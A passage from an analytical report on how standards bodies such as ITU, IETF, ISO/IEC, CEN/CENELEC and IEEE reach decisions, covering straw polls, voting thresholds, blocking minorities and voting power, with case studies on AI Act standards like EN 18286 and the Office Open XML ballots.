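Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet governance, described an informal count at WCIT in CircleID's *WCIT and Internet Governance* (2012). Long after midnight on the night of 12 December, the conference was discussing a resolution, and some delegates wanted to add a passage recognising the private sector's role in running the internet. Saudi Arabia objected, and Russia threatened to bring back a more radical document if the text changed. At nearly two in the morning, the chair, Mohamed Nasser al-Ghanim, said he wanted to measure the temperature of the room. Kleinwächter estimated that 50 to 60 delegations signalled support for the resolution and 30 to 40 wanted to delete it, while some delegates were asleep. The chair announced that the resolution would stay in unchanged and closed the meeting.

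"Had we known that it was a vote, we might well have acted differently," Spain's delegate protested, according to HumanIPO. The argument resumed in the morning, according to the transcript in ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 12* (2012). New Zealand asked whether there had been a vote and wanted the record to show that it had voted against. The chair replied that it was not a vote, but that a large majority had been in favour and the conference had adopted the resolution. The Netherlands pointed out that many delegations had opposed it, so there had been no consensus either.

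By Kleinwächter's figures, between 56% and 67% of the delegations that responded were in favour, which is not obviously a large majority. Those in favour made up well under half of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty. Italy recalled, in ITU's *Plenary 13* (2012), that most of the room had stayed silent. This does not quite fit Kleinwächter's estimate, and there was no official count to settle the discrepancy. If al-Ghanim had called a vote, there would have been a count, and delegates would have known they were voting.

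The conference held a real vote that evening on a different question. African countries wanted the treaty's preamble to recognise that states have a right of access to international telecommunications services. After a long argument, Iran moved to close the debate and vote by show of hands. According to ITU's *Plenary 14* (2012), the motion to close the debate passed by 93 to zero with 16 abstentions, and the new sentence passed by 77 to 33 with eight abstentions. The United States then announced that it could not sign the treaty. Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* that 89 of the 144 delegations signed.

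The split came mainly from causes other than the straw poll. The United States had opposed any resolution on the internet before the chair took the room's temperature, and several countries also objected to the treaty's provisions on spam and network security. EDRi's *WCIT* (2012), an account from a European digital rights group, calls the sentence about states' access "the nail in the coffin". It also mentions that taking the temperature was later found to be common ITU practice, meant to help reach consensus.

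The poll still affected the negotiations. The next morning, Sweden and the Netherlands asked to see the whole package before agreeing to more of its parts, and the Netherlands referred directly to what had happened overnight. The conference approved the resolution again late that evening, in two readings, and ITU's *Plenary 15* (2012) records no objection. By then the United States had said it would not sign, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

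Al-Ghanim could have avoided much of the trouble by explaining before the poll what would follow from it. He used the result to end the discussion, which Resnick warns IETF chairs not to do. The ITU still rarely votes, although its 2024 standards assembly voted on who would lead its study groups, according to the DNS Research Federation.

### AI Preferences at the IETF

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to let websites state how AI developers may use their content. A news site could allow search engines to use its articles but ask AI companies not to train models on them. The group is developing a vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to content, including through robots.txt, a file that many websites already use to instruct automated visitors.

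Agreement seemed close in the summer of 2025. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) reported that after a two-day meeting in July, the chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, saw a reasonable level of consensus on the vocabulary, with two issues still open. Open Future is not neutral, since the draft was based on its proposal and one of its staff co-edits it. But the chairs had been optimistic too, reporting in June that the group was close to finishing (Nottingham and Krishnan, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, 2025).

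In September the chairs issued a "last call", which asks everyone on the mailing list whether a document is ready. It resembles a straw poll, but people are supposed to give reasons, and those who missed the meetings can answer too. The chairs concluded that there was no consensus. They did not adopt the majority view or look for a sufficient percentage. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 and reopened the basic definitions. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the group's November meeting, describes the group as effectively "back to square one".

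The July meeting predicted the last call poorly, perhaps because the people who came were not typical of those on the list, or because they found it easier to accept a general approach than a final text. A smaller drafting group had the same difficulty in Zurich in October. It produced a definition of AI output, but Open Future (2025) noted that the drafters disagreed about whether to include output that goes to other software instead of to people. The same arguments came up when the full group discussed the definition.

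By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms to agree on a smaller standard first. Participants still disagreed about how to define "search", and some worried that sites which opted out of AI training would disappear from search results, according to the group's minutes (IETF, 2026). The group discussed definitions of search and AI training at another meeting in April. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) lists its decisions as preliminary until the mailing list confirms them.

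The August 2026 deadline has passed, and the IETF group does not seem to have published a standard yet. W3C chairs could have called a vote in a deadlock like this, but the IETF's chairs could only keep looking for a text that people would accept. The search has taken more than a year, and the group has given up many of its original terms in the process. A vote might have been faster, but it might not have achieved much, because the preferences only work if AI companies respect them, and companies that lost the vote could have ignored the result.

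## Formal ballots: thresholds and voting weights

A formal vote can end a deadlock that an IETF chair would have to resolve through discussion, but winning one usually takes much more than half the votes. In ISO and IEC, countries with just over a quarter of the votes can defeat a draft, and in CEN three countries can be enough. A blocking minority is a group just large enough to defeat a proposal. Its size depends on the threshold, how the body counts votes, and who abstains.

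### The two tests in ISO and IEC

Under the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives, a draft passes either the enquiry ballot or the final ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second test includes the votes of O-members and of national bodies with no status in the committee. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments don't count in either test.

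If only P-members vote, the second test decides the result. A draft with at most 25% of votes against it has at least 75% in favour, so it also passes the two-thirds test, and the effective threshold is 75%. With 30 votes, a quarter is 7.5, so a draft passes with seven votes against and fails with eight.

Votes from outside the committee can rescue a draft or sink it, as these invented results show.

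| P-members (yes–no) | Other national bodies (yes–no) | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–7 | 0–0 | 76.7% | 23.3% | Approved |
| 22–8 | 0–0 | 73.3% | 26.7% | Rejected |
| 20–10 | 0–0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | Rejected |
| 20–10 | 12–0 | 66.7% | 23.8% | Approved |
| 19–11 | 30–0 | 63.3% | 18.3% | Rejected |
| 22–3 | 0–5 | 88.0% | 26.7% | Rejected |

In the fourth row, 12 other national bodies vote yes and the draft passes, although 10 would have been enough. P-member support is exactly two-thirds. If one more P-member had voted no, the draft would have failed however many other national bodies voted yes, as the fifth row shows.

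The last row uses the earlier example of a committee of 25 P-members in which three countries objected to a broad definition of "AI system". Five "no" votes from outside the committee would give them a blocking minority. If nobody outside votes, they need four more P-members to vote "no", for a total of seven. They would have needed nine in the two-thirds vote that a chair can hold on a revised committee draft. A draft with 17 P-members in favour and eight against would pass that earlier vote, with 68%, but fail the enquiry ballot even if every member voted the same way again.

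Abstentions can also decide a result, because a country that mildly favours a draft in effect helps its opponents by abstaining. Suppose that six of 30 P-members oppose a draft and the other 24 would support it. The draft passes if everyone votes. But if seven of the 24 abstain because they have no strong views, the six objectors have 26% of the remaining votes and the draft fails.

If a "no" vote comes with comments that are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact the national body within two weeks. If they can't agree, the technical management board takes up the matter. One disputed vote can change the outcome. A draft with eight "no" votes out of 30 (27%) fails, but if one of the eight is not counted, the share falls to seven out of 29 (24%) and the draft passes. The rule for new projects is more lenient toward objectors, because the secretariat isn't allowed to judge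 whether their reasons are valid.

The threshold for new projects is now two-thirds, up from the simple majority of P-members described in an older ISO guide. Approving a new project still takes less support than approving the finished standard.

If a draft can't pass as an International Standard, the committee can instead publish it as a Technical Specification, which needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting and has no one-quarter test. A draft with 21 P-members in favour and nine against fails as an International Standard but passes as a Technical Specification. Objectors who defeat a standard may therefore still see the same text published as a less prestigious document.

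### How other bodies count

The other main bodies that write AI standards use different majorities, and some of them give certain voters more votes than others.

| Body and procedure | Who votes | What approval requires |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | National bodies, one vote each, with a second count by population | 55% of the countries voting, with at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
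| CENELEC | National bodies, one vote each, with a second count using fixed weights from 3 to 29 | More than half of the countries voting, with at least 71% of the weighted votes |
| ETSI, European Standards | National bodies, with fixed weights | 71% of the weighted votes |
| ETSI, its own standards | Members, with more votes for those in higher fee classes | 71% of the weighted votes |
| ITU-T, traditional approval | States | 70% of the states that reply agree to consider the text, and then no state at the meeting opposes it |
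| ITU-T, alternative approval | States and other members comment; states settle what is left | No unresolved objection after a four-week last call or, failing that, no more than one state opposed at a meeting |
| IEEE SA | Those who joined the ballot group | 75% of ballots returned, fewer than 30% of them abstentions, and 75% of the yes and no votes in favour |

ITU-T uses its traditional procedure for standards with regulatory or policy implications and its alternative procedure for more technical work. A single state can block a text under the traditional procedure but needs another state to join it under the alternative one.

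At IEEE SA, a draft needs broad participation to pass, but it does not need the support of most of the ballot group. If 75 people in a group of 100 return their ballots and 22 of them abstain, the draft can pass by 40 votes to 13.

The European voting rules will decide which standards companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The CEN-CENELEC internal regulations (2026) give the current thresholds and every country's weight. CEN and CENELEC have the same 34 member countries but now weight their votes differently. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (Meyer, Böll and Legat, 2025) describes both organisations as using the weights from the EU's Treaty of Nice, which gave large countries more votes than small ones but fewer than their populations would justify. That is out of date for CEN, which now uses population figures directly.

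Germany has 18% of the population of CENELEC's members from the European Economic Area (EEA) but 9% of their weighted votes. Malta has about 0.1% of the population and 0.9% of the votes. A draft from JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, goes to a ballot only in the organisation that leads the project, under that organisation's rules. The committee chooses the lead when it proposes the project, long before anyone knows who will object to the draft.

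A committee can send out a draft with less support than it will need in the ballot. If the chair of a CEN or CENELEC committee doubts that there is consensus, a majority of the members can decide to send out the draft anyway. The draft must then meet the higher thresholds in the table at the enquiry ballot.

Losing a vote also has greater consequences in CEN and CENELEC than in ISO. Once either body approves a European standard in the normal way, every member, including those that voted no, has to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO and IEC members may adopt international standards, but they can usually choose not to.

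While a draft is out for ballot, CEN and CENELEC don't allow formal discussion of it at official meetings, and members may not use the official document systems to circulate their positions. National bodies can presumably still discuss the draft privately, so the rule makes it hard for outsiders to know how a blocking minority formed.

### Who decides on standards requested by the Commission

In December 2022 the EU adopted Regulation 2022/2480, which gives only national standards bodies from the EU and the EEA the final say in certain decisions about standards that the European Commission has requested. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of ETSI, where companies vote directly and the largest have the most votes, but the law also affects CEN and CENELEC, which have members outside the EEA.

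According to CEN's *Voting policy*, the regulation covers decisions to accept or refuse a request, to take on the projects needed to fulfil it, and to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. All of these decisions are covered for the AI Act standards.

CEN and CENELEC comply by counting votes twice. The first count includes all 34 members. The second includes only the 29 members from the EEA, which are the national bodies of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. The other five members, from Britain, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and Türkiye, can still vote and represent 27% of the population in CEN's count, but they can't determine the outcome.

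| All 34 members | The 29 EEA members | Ordinary standard | Standard requested by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | Approved | Approved |
| Against | In favour | Approved | Approved |
| In favour | Against | Approved | Pending, and EEA members decide |
| Against | Against | Rejected | Rejected |

The two systems differ only in the third row. Suppose Germany, France and Austria vote against a CEN draft and the other 31 members vote for it. In the full count, the countries in favour have 74% of the population, so an ordinary standard passes and the three countries that opposed it have to adopt it. In the EEA count, the countries in favour have 64.7%, just under the required 65%, so the result of the final ballot on a standard that the Commission requested is "pending".

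The committee has two weeks to discuss a pending result and advise CEN's technical board, which oversees the committees. If the board can't reach consensus, its EEA members take a weighted vote. The three countries will win if nobody changes their mind, but the procedure gives the others a few more weeks to persuade one of the three. At the enquiry stage, a pending result can wait for the final ballot.

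If a standard passes only because of the EEA count, as in the second row, the EEA members must adopt it, along with any other members that voted for it. Britain, which is outside the EEA, could vote against an AI Act standard that passed this way and would not have to adopt it.

CEN (2026) explained in a webinar that a committee can also vote to remove a standard's link to legislation, so that CEN no longer offers it for citation in the Official Journal. The standard would still exist, but it would not give a presumption of conformity. Removing the link requires a weighted vote, as does withdrawing a European standard altogether, but a simple majority is enough to request a second final ballot on a harmonised standard.

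### Voting weight and voting power

A country with twice as many votes as another does not necessarily have twice as much influence on the result. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence. Of all the ways the other voters could vote, it is the share in which this voter's switch from no to yes would change the result.

Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes to pass. There are ten votes in total, so it needs at least eight. For each country, the other three can vote in eight different ways.

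| Country | Votes | When its switch changes the result | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | When those in favour are B and C, B and D, or B, C and D | 3/8 |
| B | 3 | When those in favour are A and C, A and D, or A, C and D | 3/8 |
| C | 2 | When those in favour are A and B | 1/8 |
| D | 1 | When those in favour are A and B | 1/8 |

A has more votes than B but no more power, because neither can pass a proposal without the other. Together they have seven votes, one short of the threshold, so they also need support from either C, which has two votes, or D, which has one.

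The threshold matters as much as the weights. If the same four countries decided by simple majority, a proposal would need six votes and the numbers would be 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. C would then be as powerful as B and three times as powerful as D. (These add up to more than one because several countries can be decisive at once. Some authors rescale them to add up to one, which makes no difference in the 71% example.)

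A weighted vote can even have no effect on the outcome. In the 1960s, Banzhaf pointed out that the six votes on the county board of Nassau County, New York, were weighted 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed for a majority. Any two of the three largest votes were enough to pass a proposal, and no proposal could pass with only one of them, so the members with 21, 2 and 2 votes could never change the result.

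In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, so all P-members have equal power in a ballot. Other national bodies have less power because their votes affect only the one-quarter test.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic. National bodies often have similar reasons for liking or disliking a draft, and some groups of countries vote together, as EU members do on UN vehicle rules. The index also leaves out what happens before the ballot. A small country that supplies the project editor may affect a standard more than a large one that only votes. The index is more useful for testing the assumption that weight equals power than for predicting who will get their way. For predictions, it helps to look at which actual countries could block a draft.

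### Which countries can block a European standard

The table below uses the 2026 weights and assumes that all 29 EEA members vote. The count of EEA members' votes is the one that matters for the AI Act. In CEN, opponents can block a draft with more than 35% of the population or with 14 countries, because a draft needs the support of 55% of the countries. In CENELEC, they need more than 29% of the weighted votes or 15 countries, because a draft needs the support of more than half of the countries.

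| Countries voting no | Population in CEN | Blocks in CEN? | Weight in CENELEC | Blocks in CENELEC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 33.3% | No | 17.4% | No |
| Germany, France, Austria | 35.3% | Yes | 20.4% | No |
| Germany, Italy, Netherlands | 35.2% | Yes | 21.3% | No |
| France, Spain, Poland | 33.7% | No | 24.9% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.3% | Yes | 26.1% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 48.3% | Yes | 29.1% | Yes |
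| Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden | 6.2% | No | 10.2% | No |
| The 14 smallest countries | 9.5% | Yes | 22.5% | No |
| The 15 smallest countries | 10.9% | Yes | 25.5% | Yes |

If everyone votes, no two countries can block a draft in either organisation. In CEN, Germany and France can block one with Austria's help, but Bulgaria, with 6.4 million people, is too small to make up the difference. In CENELEC, Germany, France and Italy still need a fourth country with a weight of at least ten, such as Austria or Sweden.

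Small countries can block too. The 14 smallest have less than a tenth of the EEA population but can together defeat a CEN draft, because the other 15 countries are only 52% of the members. In practice the large countries have a considerable advantage, because organising 14 national bodies is much harder than organising three, and all 14 would need a reason to oppose the same text.

Abstentions help a blocking minority here, as they do in ISO, because CEN excludes the population of a country that abstains. If Poland abstains, Germany and France have 36.2% of the remaining population and can block a draft by themselves. A country in Poland's position might abstain only because its experts disagreed, and still give two larger countries the power to block the draft.

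### How AI drafts have done in ballots

The best-documented case of an AI standard failing a ballot is EN 18286, the European standard on quality management under the AI Act. Its enquiry ballot closed in January 2026. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 reported in its February newsletter that the draft had failed on both the number of countries in favour and the population criterion. The draft also received 1,288 comments.

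The newsletter does not give the vote count, but the size of the opposition can be roughly estimated from the rules. The reference to population means that the CEN thresholds applied. For the draft to miss the first threshold, more than 45% of the national bodies voting must have opposed it, which is at least 14 countries if all the EEA members voted. The opposition was therefore much broader than a few large countries using their weight.

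The draft did not have to go through another enquiry. In CEN and CENELEC, a committee whose draft fails an enquiry can revise it in light of the comments and send it straight to a final ballot, which ISO and IEC don't allow. A European committee can also choose a second enquiry, but it can't hold a third if the second shows no consensus either.

Perhaps half of the national bodies rejected the draft of EN 18286 in January 2026, but it passed its final ballot less than five months later. That ballot closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales page for the standard, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms that the draft passed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication by the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as applying from 14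 October 2026 as a harmonised standard.

There is less information about SC 42, the worldwide committee. The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 newsletters for December 2025 and February 2026 mention eight completed ballots or consultations on its drafts, all successful. They include two amendments that add generative AI to SC 42's basic standards on terminology and machine learning, and a new project on evaluating large language models. Five of the eight were on committee drafts, which are circulated to collect comments and do not test the final thresholds. Nearly all the drafts were "approved with comments", which could describe anything from unanimous support with a few corrections to approval by a narrow margin.

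The figure of eight out of eight can't be used as a failure rate, because the newsletters cover only a selection of SC 42's work and there seem to be no public vote counts for its ballots. Most drafts probably pass, if only because a chair is not supposed to send out an enquiry draft until the P-members have reached consensus. When a draft fails, it is usually because the chair misjudged the committee or the national bodies consulted people the experts had not heard from.

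CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide to voting practice, describes the enquiry count as a measure of consensus among the members, taken after the convenor has evaluated consensus among the working group's experts. By that standard, the members corrected the convenor's judgement that the text of EN 18286 was ready when they voted on it in January. That judgement was not necessarily careless, because experts who had worked on the draft for months may well have accepted compromises that their national committees disliked when they saw the whole text.

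### What a "no" vote can win

ISO and IEC committees must respond to comments submitted with either a "yes" or a "no" vote, but they must also make "every attempt" to resolve the negative votes. Within 12 weeks of an enquiry ballot, the secretariat must report the result, all the comments, its observations on each one, and the chair's decision on what to do next. As at the committee stage, two P-members can force a meeting by disagreeing with the chair's decision.

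The bargaining power of a "no" vote depends heavily on the other votes. If 30 countries vote and eight oppose a draft, the working group needs to win over only one of them, provided the change doesn't alienate any supporters. The country whose request is easiest to meet will probably get it, while the other seven may get little. If only seven oppose the draft, it passes and the group doesn't need to win over anyone, although it may still accept good suggestions.

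This makes a negative vote risky for a moderate objector. It can join seven countries that want to rewrite the draft and hope the committee accepts its smaller request. But if the committee satisfies one of the others instead, the objector may find the new text worse than the draft it voted against.

ISO and IEC hold comments from the final ballot until the standard's next review, which may be years later. The only way to change the draft at the final ballot is to defeat it. The committee must then reconsider it in light of the technical reasons given by countries that voted no, but need not consider comments from those that voted yes.

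At IEEE SA, a drafting group that rejects a negative comment has to send the comment and its response back to the whole ballot group, whose members can then change their votes. An engineer who has found a real flaw may therefore gain supporters even after the drafting group rejects the comment, and the drafting group has a reason to deal with the flaw before others see it.

The case of EN 18286 suggests that "no" votes can win changes to an AI standard. After the failed enquiry, the project editor proposed a response to each of the 1,288 comments, and anyone dissatisfied could ask the group to reconsider. The group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for these requests. Opponents also had an extra reason to vote no. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under an exceptional procedure for the AI Act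 standards, a successful enquiry could have led straight to publication, with comments left for the next edition.

It is harder to say how much the votes changed. Some national bodies may have switched because they got what they wanted, and others because the law's deadlines were approaching and they preferred an imperfect standard to none. Comparing the enquiry draft with the published text would show the differences, but connecting a change to a particular objector would also require the comments and the national votes. The same problem arises with the best-known reversal in ISO and IEC, when a Microsoft document format failed its first ballot in 2007 and passed in 2008.

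People also get AI standards changed without a ballot. By December 2025, the European group working on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its answers to comments, although its draft had not yet gone to enquiry. The Commission, which has no vote, found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

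## Who gets a vote and who turns up

DIN holds Germany's vote on a draft, but its staff normally rely on a mirror committee to decide how to use it. This is a group of experts in Germany who follow the work of one international or European committee. A mirror committee reads the drafts, writes the country's comments, nominates experts for the working groups and decides whether the country will vote yes, no or abstain. France's mirror committee for AI is the Commission de Normalisation Intelligence Artificielle, and in the United States INCITS/AI does the same job for SC 42.

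Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a national body should take account of all the interests in its country, but each has its own rules about who may join a mirror committee and what it costs. For example, DIN generally charges companies a yearly fee for a seat, while BSI does not charge for committee membership.

Mirror committees usually seek consensus too, and a country whose experts can't agree will often abstain. This gives a determined minority some power. A company that can't persuade its mirror committee to vote no may still be able to keep the committee from voting yes, which helps the countries that oppose the draft.

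### One company in several countries

A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each of them. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained this to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* (2025), its investigation of corporate influence on European AI standards. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. Another expert, who wanted to stay anonymous, described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

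Suppose a company has one employee on the mirror committee in each of seven countries, and each committee has 20 members. The company controls none of the seven countries' votes in a ballot, because it still has to convince or at least divide the other 19 members of each committee. But if all seven countries nominate the company's employee as an expert to a working group, it has seven people in the room, and a convenor who sees seven countries represented may think a quarter of Europe agrees. Having staff in many countries therefore probably helps a company more in drafting than in balloting. The exception would be a small country whose mirror committee has only four or five active members, where one employee can make a big difference. In ISO, that country's vote counts as much as Germany's.

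Large companies also have more material to contribute. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standardisation for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it, and others then argue about that text.

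A charity with an office in one country can apply to join one mirror committee if it has the time and can pay any fee. The French non-profit SaferAI has taken part this way, as a member of a national delegation. A charity without a seat can still comment during the public enquiry, when national bodies have to accept comments from non-members, but by then the experts have finished a complete draft. The charity also has to comment quickly, because some national consultations close before the European deadline, as CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 warned in December 2025.

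The doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) reports on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money for the work and were often frustrated.

### Counting the participants

The United States and China are P-members of SC 42. In recent years the committee has had about 40 P-members and more than 20 observers. ISO publishes the list of countries but not the experts' names or employers, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them work for Google or Huawei.

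China has led some of the committee's projects. In November 2026, its market regulator announced that Europe had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI developed under Chinese leadership, according to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. The regulator called the standard an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements, which may be premature, because adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not make a standard harmonised. The Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, unsuitable as a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

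European countries vote in both SC 42 and JTC 21, whereas the United States and China vote only in SC 42. An article from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US non-profit, describes the complaint that Europeans get "two bites at the cherry". American and Chinese companies have more access to JTC 21 than their governments do, because they can join through their European branches.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who sits on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and public documents and interviewed more than ten people active in the field. They found 143 people who said they were involved.

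| Who they work for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the 54 corporate representatives came from European companies, though usually only one from each. Nearly a quarter came from US companies, which more often sent several. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Four people worked for Huawei, the only Chinese company in the count. These figures exclude former employees, of whom IBM alone had six.

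The count is a useful start, but people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a written reply to the campaigners' questions, gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. The 78 people from corporations and consultancies would be under 39% of that total, so the count alone does not prove that business has a majority.

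The Commission acknowledged that most participants still came from industry, but argued that this was to be expected for highly technical standards. It also pointed out that civil society had many more experts working on AI standards than on standards for other product safety laws.

Thirteen months later, the European Commission gave a different picture, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on an internal platform that only participants can use.

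The membership may have changed between the two counts, but much of the difference could also come from how consultants were classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with the corporations and got 55%. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independents in a questionnaire, industry's share of the sample would have been only 38%. A consultant may have one client or a dozen, and neither source shows who was paying. The Commission also didn't say how many experts answered the questionnaire, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer.

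CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, along with observers from Japan and Canada. Around 12 of the 34 member countries therefore had nobody registered, but they can still vote on every draft. Some may follow the drafts closely from home, while others may have a mirror committee for AI that rarely meets, or none at all, and may vote on the advice of whoever contacts them.

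### Taking part without a vote

EU law gives a special position to organisations representing four interests that tend to be weak in standardisation. They are often called Annex III organisations, after the part of the EU's standardisation regulation that sets out the criteria they must meet.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all the working groups |
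| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Provides the convenor of a working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |

The grants the European Commission listed cover all of each organisation's work on standards, not only its work on AI. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing standards on subjects ranging from firefighting equipment to hairdressers' gloves, and 14 to 17 experts who sit on committees.

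According to CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, the four organizations may join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, and they receive the working documents. In a working group they have the same rights as every other expert. They can also comment on a draft during the enquiry and the final ballot.

Only they can submit formal Opinions during a ballot. Each Opinion is favourable or unfavourable, and all the national bodies can see it while deciding how to vote. It appears next to the results but does not count towards them. ETUC's slides in the presentation describe the Opinion as "nice to have" but with limited force, and ETUC rarely uses it. An Opinion might sway an undecided national body, but a mirror committee that has spent a month on its position is unlikely to reopen it.

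ETUC can influence votes only through the 34 national bodies, and it does not have enough experts to send one to each. It can ask its member unions to join their national mirror committees, but a union in Lisbon or Riga may have no one who can understand a draft on the robustness of neural networks.

Organisations that can't vote therefore have the most influence when decisions are made without a vote. SBS, for example, provides the convenor of the group that drafted EN 18286 and that is also responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment, although SBS can't vote on any of these drafts. In a working group, a well-prepared consumer expert can hold up a clause until someone answers their objection. If the members expect a ballot, they have less reason to answer, because the expert can't vote and may have no allies who can.

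Non-voting organisations find it harder to take part in ISO's work because they have no automatic right to do so. ETUC can send experts to SC 42 only because it has become a liaison there.

### The ballots on Microsoft's document format

Outsiders rarely see attempts to change who votes. The clearest case is the fight over Office Open XML, the file format that Microsoft Word and Excel use. A rival format, OpenDocument, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2006. Governments were starting to prefer standardised formats when they bought software, so Microsoft wanted the same status for its own. The industry body Ecma International submitted Office Open XML to JTC 1 under a fast-track procedure, so national bodies voted on a finished text of about 6,000 pages that no ISO/IEC working group had drafted.

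The five-month ballot closed on 2 September 2007, under the same two-thirds and one-quarter tests as today. In the months before the deadline, JTC 1 grew from 30 P-members to 41, with Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta and Pakistan among the newcomers. They could have voted without becoming P-members, but their votes would have counted only in the one-quarter test.

Nine of the 11 newcomers voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. The draft still failed both tests. National bodies then met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider about a thousand proposed changes, and they settled most of them in a block vote without discussion. Countries had until 29 March to change their votes, and this time the draft passed.

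| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| P-members, yes–no | 17–15 (53% in favour) | 24–8 (75% in favour) |
| All national bodies, votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| P-members without the 11 newcomers, yes–no | 8–14 (36% in favour) | 16–6 (73% in favour) |
| Result | Rejected | Approved |

The last comparison suggests that the newcomers did not decide either ballot. Without them, the draft would have failed by a wider margin in 2007 and would still have passed the two-thirds test in 2008. The result changed because established members such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Denmark switched from no to yes. They may have been persuaded by the changes to the text or by Microsoft's lobbying. IBM, which supported OpenDocument, had campaigned hard against the draft.

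Some of the fiercest disputes were inside the national committees. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the committee shortly before it met on 27 August 2007. The committee voted 25 to 6 in favour, with three abstentions. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted yes, and said it had withdrawn the offer. Three days after the meeting, the Swedish national body cancelled the vote because one company had voted more than once, not because of the offer. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

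The rules allowed new members to join the committee just before the vote. Sweden would presumably have voted yes if the company that voted twice had voted only once.

Norway's national body overrode its experts in March 2008 when it changed the country's vote from no to yes. Steve Pepper, who chaired the Norwegian mirror committee, protested to ISO that 80% of the committee had opposed the change. A mirror committee's advice is usually decisive, but the vote belongs to the national body. Norway's vote did not determine the outcome. If Norway had voted no, the draft would still have passed the two-thirds test with 23 in favour and nine against. It would have failed only if at least three countries that voted yes, including Norway, had voted no.

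Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008. Many countries had joined SC 34, the subcommittee on document formats, around the time of the ballot. Many of these new members were apparently interested only in that vote, and in the following weeks several unrelated SC 34 ballots failed because fewer than half of the P-members responded.

### Dominance at IEEE 802.20

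In ISO, a company that wants more votes has to work through countries. In the IEEE groups that write standards for wireless networks, the voters were individuals, so a company could get more votes by sending more people or paying consultants to attend.

The 802.20 working group was writing a standard for mobile broadband in vehicles. Qualcomm was one of the main supporters of the leading proposal. Intel and Motorola, which were backing a competing technology, filed appeals, arguing that they had not had enough time to prepare their own proposals. Critics also accused the group's chair, who had consulted for Qualcomm, of favouring the company.

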